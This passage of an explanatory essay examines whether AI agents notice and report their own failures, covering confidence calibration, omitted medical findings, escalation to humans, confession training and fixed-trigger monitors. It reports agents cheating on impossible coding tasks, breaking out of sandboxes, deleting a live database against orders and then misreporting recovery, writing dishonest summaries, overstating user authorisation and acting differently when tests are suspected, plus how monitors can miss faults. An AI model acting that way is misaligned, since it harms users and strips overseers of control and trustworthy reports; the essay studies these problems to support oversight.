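The estimates fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the decline is poor evidence of growing awareness of trouble. Claude's estimates dropped by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. A rule that called a person whenever the estimate dropped sharply would therefore have interrupted good runs as often as bad ones. Gemini's estimates ranked runs somewhat better from the halfway point, with a score of 0.64, but that is still a weak signal.

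Claude's average also shows how calibration can mislead. It went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low, so it must have been about right at some moment in between, only because it was falling.

Even an accurate warning is useless after the damage is done, so a software agent's lead time is naturally measured in steps before an action that nobody can reverse. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, and step 28 deletes records that have no backup. A warning halfway through, at step 20, leaves eight steps, while a warning at 75%, at step 30, comes two steps after the deletion. Kaddour's team did not need to measure this lead time, because nobody has to use a faulty piece of test code.

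Unlike an aircraft in flight, software can usually wait, so whether an agent stops after a warning matters more than how early the warning comes. If it stops, a person can take an hour to read the code, even if only one step remains. Otherwise, the agent may take eight more steps before anyone has finished reading the warning.

Kaddour's estimates also all came in response to a question. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, list unprompted failure detection among the things researchers should measure in agents, and suggest testing for it with unsolvable tasks. They ran no experiment, but a study of medical reports has measured how much models leave out when nobody asks.

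### Hazards that nobody asked about

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a nodule, a small spot on the lung, along with something more urgent, such as a collapsed lung that was putting pressure on the heart. When Shin asked four models to report all significant findings, they mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they often left it out:

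| Model | Urgent finding reported in a nodule work-up |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

The models' answers to the open question show that they could recognise the danger. They could also do the work they were asked for, since 91% of the work-ups across the four models were complete. In a version with images, Shin placed a yellow star on chest X-rays and told the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it for nearly every image when asked to describe everything it saw.

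Following instructions is a good defence for the models in another condition, where Shin told them to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, and all four left out every urgent finding. It is a weaker defence when a doctor simply asks for a detailed work-up, because that is not a request to keep quiet about a collapsed lung. Shin replies that people miss things for the same reason. In a well-known experiment, people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

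Larger models were not reliably better. Shin gave 24 of the scenarios to three flagship models. GPT-5 left out the urgent finding in every valid response, although it hit its output limit so often that only nine nodule work-ups could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83%, and in 96% even when told not to mention it and that doing so would count as a failure. So a model can report a hazard without being asked, and the difference between models probably comes from how their developers trained them.

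The length of the answer also seemed to matter. With one narrow question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never included the urgent finding. With three questions, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding 88% of the time, though the two OpenAI models still never did. A designer who restricts an agent to short status messages may therefore be cutting out warnings it would otherwise have given.

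Shin's remedy was a separate critic model, which received the scan description and the finished report and was told to flag any critical finding that the report had omitted. In 24 scenarios in which GPT-4o mini had left out every urgent finding, the critic caught all 24. It also raised three alerts on 24 scans with no urgent findings, though it did not invent a new emergency in any of them. If one report in 100 omitted something urgent, a critic with those error rates would give about 12 needless alerts for every real one.

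### Stopping to ask for help

An agent that correctly judges a task to be beyond it may still go ahead. Wang tested this in MIRROR by first measuring which subjects each model was weak in, and then giving it tasks that mixed subjects. For each part of a task, the model could answer alone, use a tool or refer the question to a person. A confident failure meant that the model answered alone in a weak subject and got it wrong. Wang compared four arrangements:

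| Arrangement | Confident failures in weak subjects |
| --- | --- |
| The model gets no information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| It gets its own scores for each subject | 60.5% |
| It gets its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide what it may answer alone | 14.3% |

Telling the models about their own weaknesses made no difference. Giving them an instruction helped a little, and no longer letting them decide whether to answer helped most. Part of that last improvement follows from how the measure is defined, since a model can't fail confidently on a question it isn't allowed to answer, and a program that referred every question to a person would have no confident failures.

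The drawbacks of the referrals are therefore a better test. About 39% were unnecessary because the model would have managed alone. When the helper who received the questions was right only half the time, the whole system still got 47.5% of tasks right, up from 37%. Wang calculated that a helper who was right 80% of the time would produce a gain of 25 points over the unassisted model. Outside routing did help, but by less than the fall from 60% to 14% suggests.

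Most of the 16 models MIRROR covered were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model. All are more than a year old, so the size of the gap may differ in current models.

Newer models have shown more restraint in tests. An impossible task is a useful test because the only honest response is to stop and report that the task can't be done. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no legitimate solution, for example by finding a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. When the instructions forbade cheating, it still cheated on 20%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% without that instruction and 37.5% with it.

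Anthropic later tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement within half a year. The newest model usually stays within its limits when it can't finish a task, but these results don't show how often it tells anyone it is stuck.

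The improvement is also hard to interpret. The new model voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The model may behave more carefully when it suspects a test, as a pilot might with an examiner on board.

### Admitting a failure afterwards

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run a destructive command against his instructions and called this a catastrophic failure.

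The agent's account was true and clearer than most accident reports, but it came after the deletion and only because Lemkin asked. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored, which still mattered. It told him that restoring the data was impossible, but he later did it himself. An accurate account of what has happened can make a reader too ready to believe the agent's next claim. Replit responded by separating its agents' development databases from live ones, a protection that works whatever the agent reports.

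An agent may also be unaware that it has failed. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviewers rated 72% of the failed solutions at least 70% likely to succeed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs instead of checking whether the code was correct lowered that share to 45%. In one task, which required a library catalogue to display an extra identifier, the ordinary reviewer gave the solution an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% because it traced the code further and found that a later step would drop the identifier.

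For Claude and Gemini, the bug hunt lowered the estimates more on failed solutions than on successful ones, which suggests that it found real problems. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered both by about the same amount, and rescaling the original estimates would have corrected the overconfidence better. The bug hunt also cost more, at 52 cents a task instead of 23.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help either. Before the work began, the three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. All three predicted success too often, so their errors were far from independent.

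Published results for newer models suggest that false reports have become much rarer. Digital Applied (2026) cites the assessment that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, in which the new model wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that it was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task.

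Other findings in that document are less favourable. Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert something false more often than Mythos 5 when it judged the harm to be low. It also declined to answer factual questions less often, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic also found cases in which the model worked around a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored outputs. A user who relied on the agent's account of its permissions would have missed them.

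Daily use also reveals faults that an honesty test may not cover. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, which found that the model repeatedly skipped checks that take almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An agent that skips a test and writes that the code works may not be lying deliberately, but it has no evidence for the claim, and the reader can't tell this from the claim itself.

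### Whether models can detect their own states

Lemkin's agent also gave a reason for the deletion, writing that it had panicked when a query returned no results. People write such sentences about themselves, so a model could produce one by imitation, even with no internal state corresponding to panic.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for a way to check such reports. He recorded the pattern of activity a concept produces inside a model, then added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he knew what he had injected, he could check whether the answer was right. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. Kaddour and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models have a limited but functional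 awareness of their internal states.

A detector that misses four cases out of five is a poor alarm, and detecting an injected concept is very different from recognizing that a task is going badly. Still, the result means that a model's report about itself can depend on what is happening inside it, which imitation alone would not explain.

The information in a model's internal activity seems to be richer than what comes out in its answers. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared ways to predict whether an agent would complete tasks in three programming settings. The agent used a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. One predictor used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and another used its internal activations:

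| Setting | Ranking from word probabilities | Ranking from internal activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bash | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| SQL | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Python | 0.56 | 0.71 |

A designer who can read the model's activations may therefore get a better warning from them than from the agent's text. Customers of proprietary models usually don't have access to the activations.

### Training a model to report doubt

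Training that rewards a model only for finishing tasks gives it no reason to state an accurate probability. Developers can add one with a scoring rule. Let c be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier reward is

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose the true chance of success is 30%. An agent that states 0.9 scores 0.99 when it succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, for an average of 0.43. An agent that states 0.3 scores 0.51 and 0.91, for an average of 0.79. Overstating or understating the true probability always lowers the average score.

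An earlier method, RLCR, used this reward for single answers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extended it to tasks with many steps. After every action, the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and training compared each estimate with the final outcome. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which did simulated household chores, played text adventures and shopped in an artificial online store.

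In live training on the household chores, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 points to below 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In training on recorded attempts, the ranking score rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the environment. Other scoring rules worked about as well, but training on the task alone left the ranking score close to what guessing would give.

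Hathidara then checked where the improvement came from. Long attempts in these environments tend to fail, so an agent could score well by lowering its confidence with each step. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, better than the trained agent in two of the three environments. With this effect removed, the agent's confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, so some of the gain was real. Gu's team had to guard against the same shortcut when they tested robots.

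The trained agent predicted failure mostly by recognising difficult tasks, much as a pilot knows which airports are difficult. It could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Norman's first officer needed that second ability, because something had started to go wrong on a routine flight.

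In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a version of GPT-5 trained to write a separate "confession" after each answer, stating whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the main answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding one. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average.

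This separation removes the main incentive to conceal, but the model still can't confess a mistake it hasn't detected. The confession also comes only after the answer is complete. A reader can still reject a document at that point, but if the agent has already deleted records, the confession comes too late to prevent the loss.

### Handing over on fixed triggers

Instead of relying on the agent's remarks, a designer can have separate software watch its actions and call a person when they match a rule. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes three triggers:

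- the agent makes the same tool call with the same inputs three times
- a task or a single call takes unusually long
- the task is ambiguous, has high stakes or involves several systems

The person then gets the original request, the history, any partial results and an explanation of which trigger fired. The repetition rule is a simple version of the metacognitive loop, since it treats a lack of progress as an anomaly. It doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or self-knowledge, and it takes a few lines of code to implement.

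Xu tested the design, but the test provides very little evidence about how well it works. An agent without the monitor succeeded in 388 of 512 runs (76%), and one with the monitor succeeded in 432 of 517 (84%). Xu attributes the difference to the monitor, but the monitor handed over only three times, and only one of those runs succeeded. At the unmonitored agent's success rate, 517 runs would have produced about 392 successes, so handover can account for at most one of the 40 extra successes.

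The unmonitored runs also averaged ten microseconds each. No language model can produce a word in that time, so the runs must have been some kind of simulation. Xu acknowledges that the test covered only one predefined type of failure.

The idea may still be sound, because loops are a real problem. Moshkovich and Zeltyn of IBM write in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) that unintended loops among cooperating agents often go undetected. They propose a fuller outside layer that would record what agents do, look for gradual changes and trace their causes, but they report no test of it.

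Fixed triggers, like any monitor for a known fault, can miss other faults. The repetition rule doesn't catch an agent that tries three slightly different commands, all hopeless, or one that deletes a database on its first attempt. Preventing the deletion requires a rule based on the type of action, such as holding every command that would delete live data until a person approves it. The warning then comes one step before the harm, which is enough because the software waits.

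Requiring an agent to ask for approval works only if the person reads the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see many requests stop paying attention to what they approve, much as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. If an agent asks permission for 50 harmless commands a day, its owner will probably approve the 51st without reading it. A designer can require approval only for the few commands that nobody can undo, and let the agent run the others freely in a copy of the system.

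An agent can make its requests for approval easier to judge by explaining them. The question "Delete table 14?" gives the owner little to go on. If the agent also says what it was trying to do, what it expected to find in the table and what it has not checked, the owner can compare this with the facts and may notice an error before the command runs.
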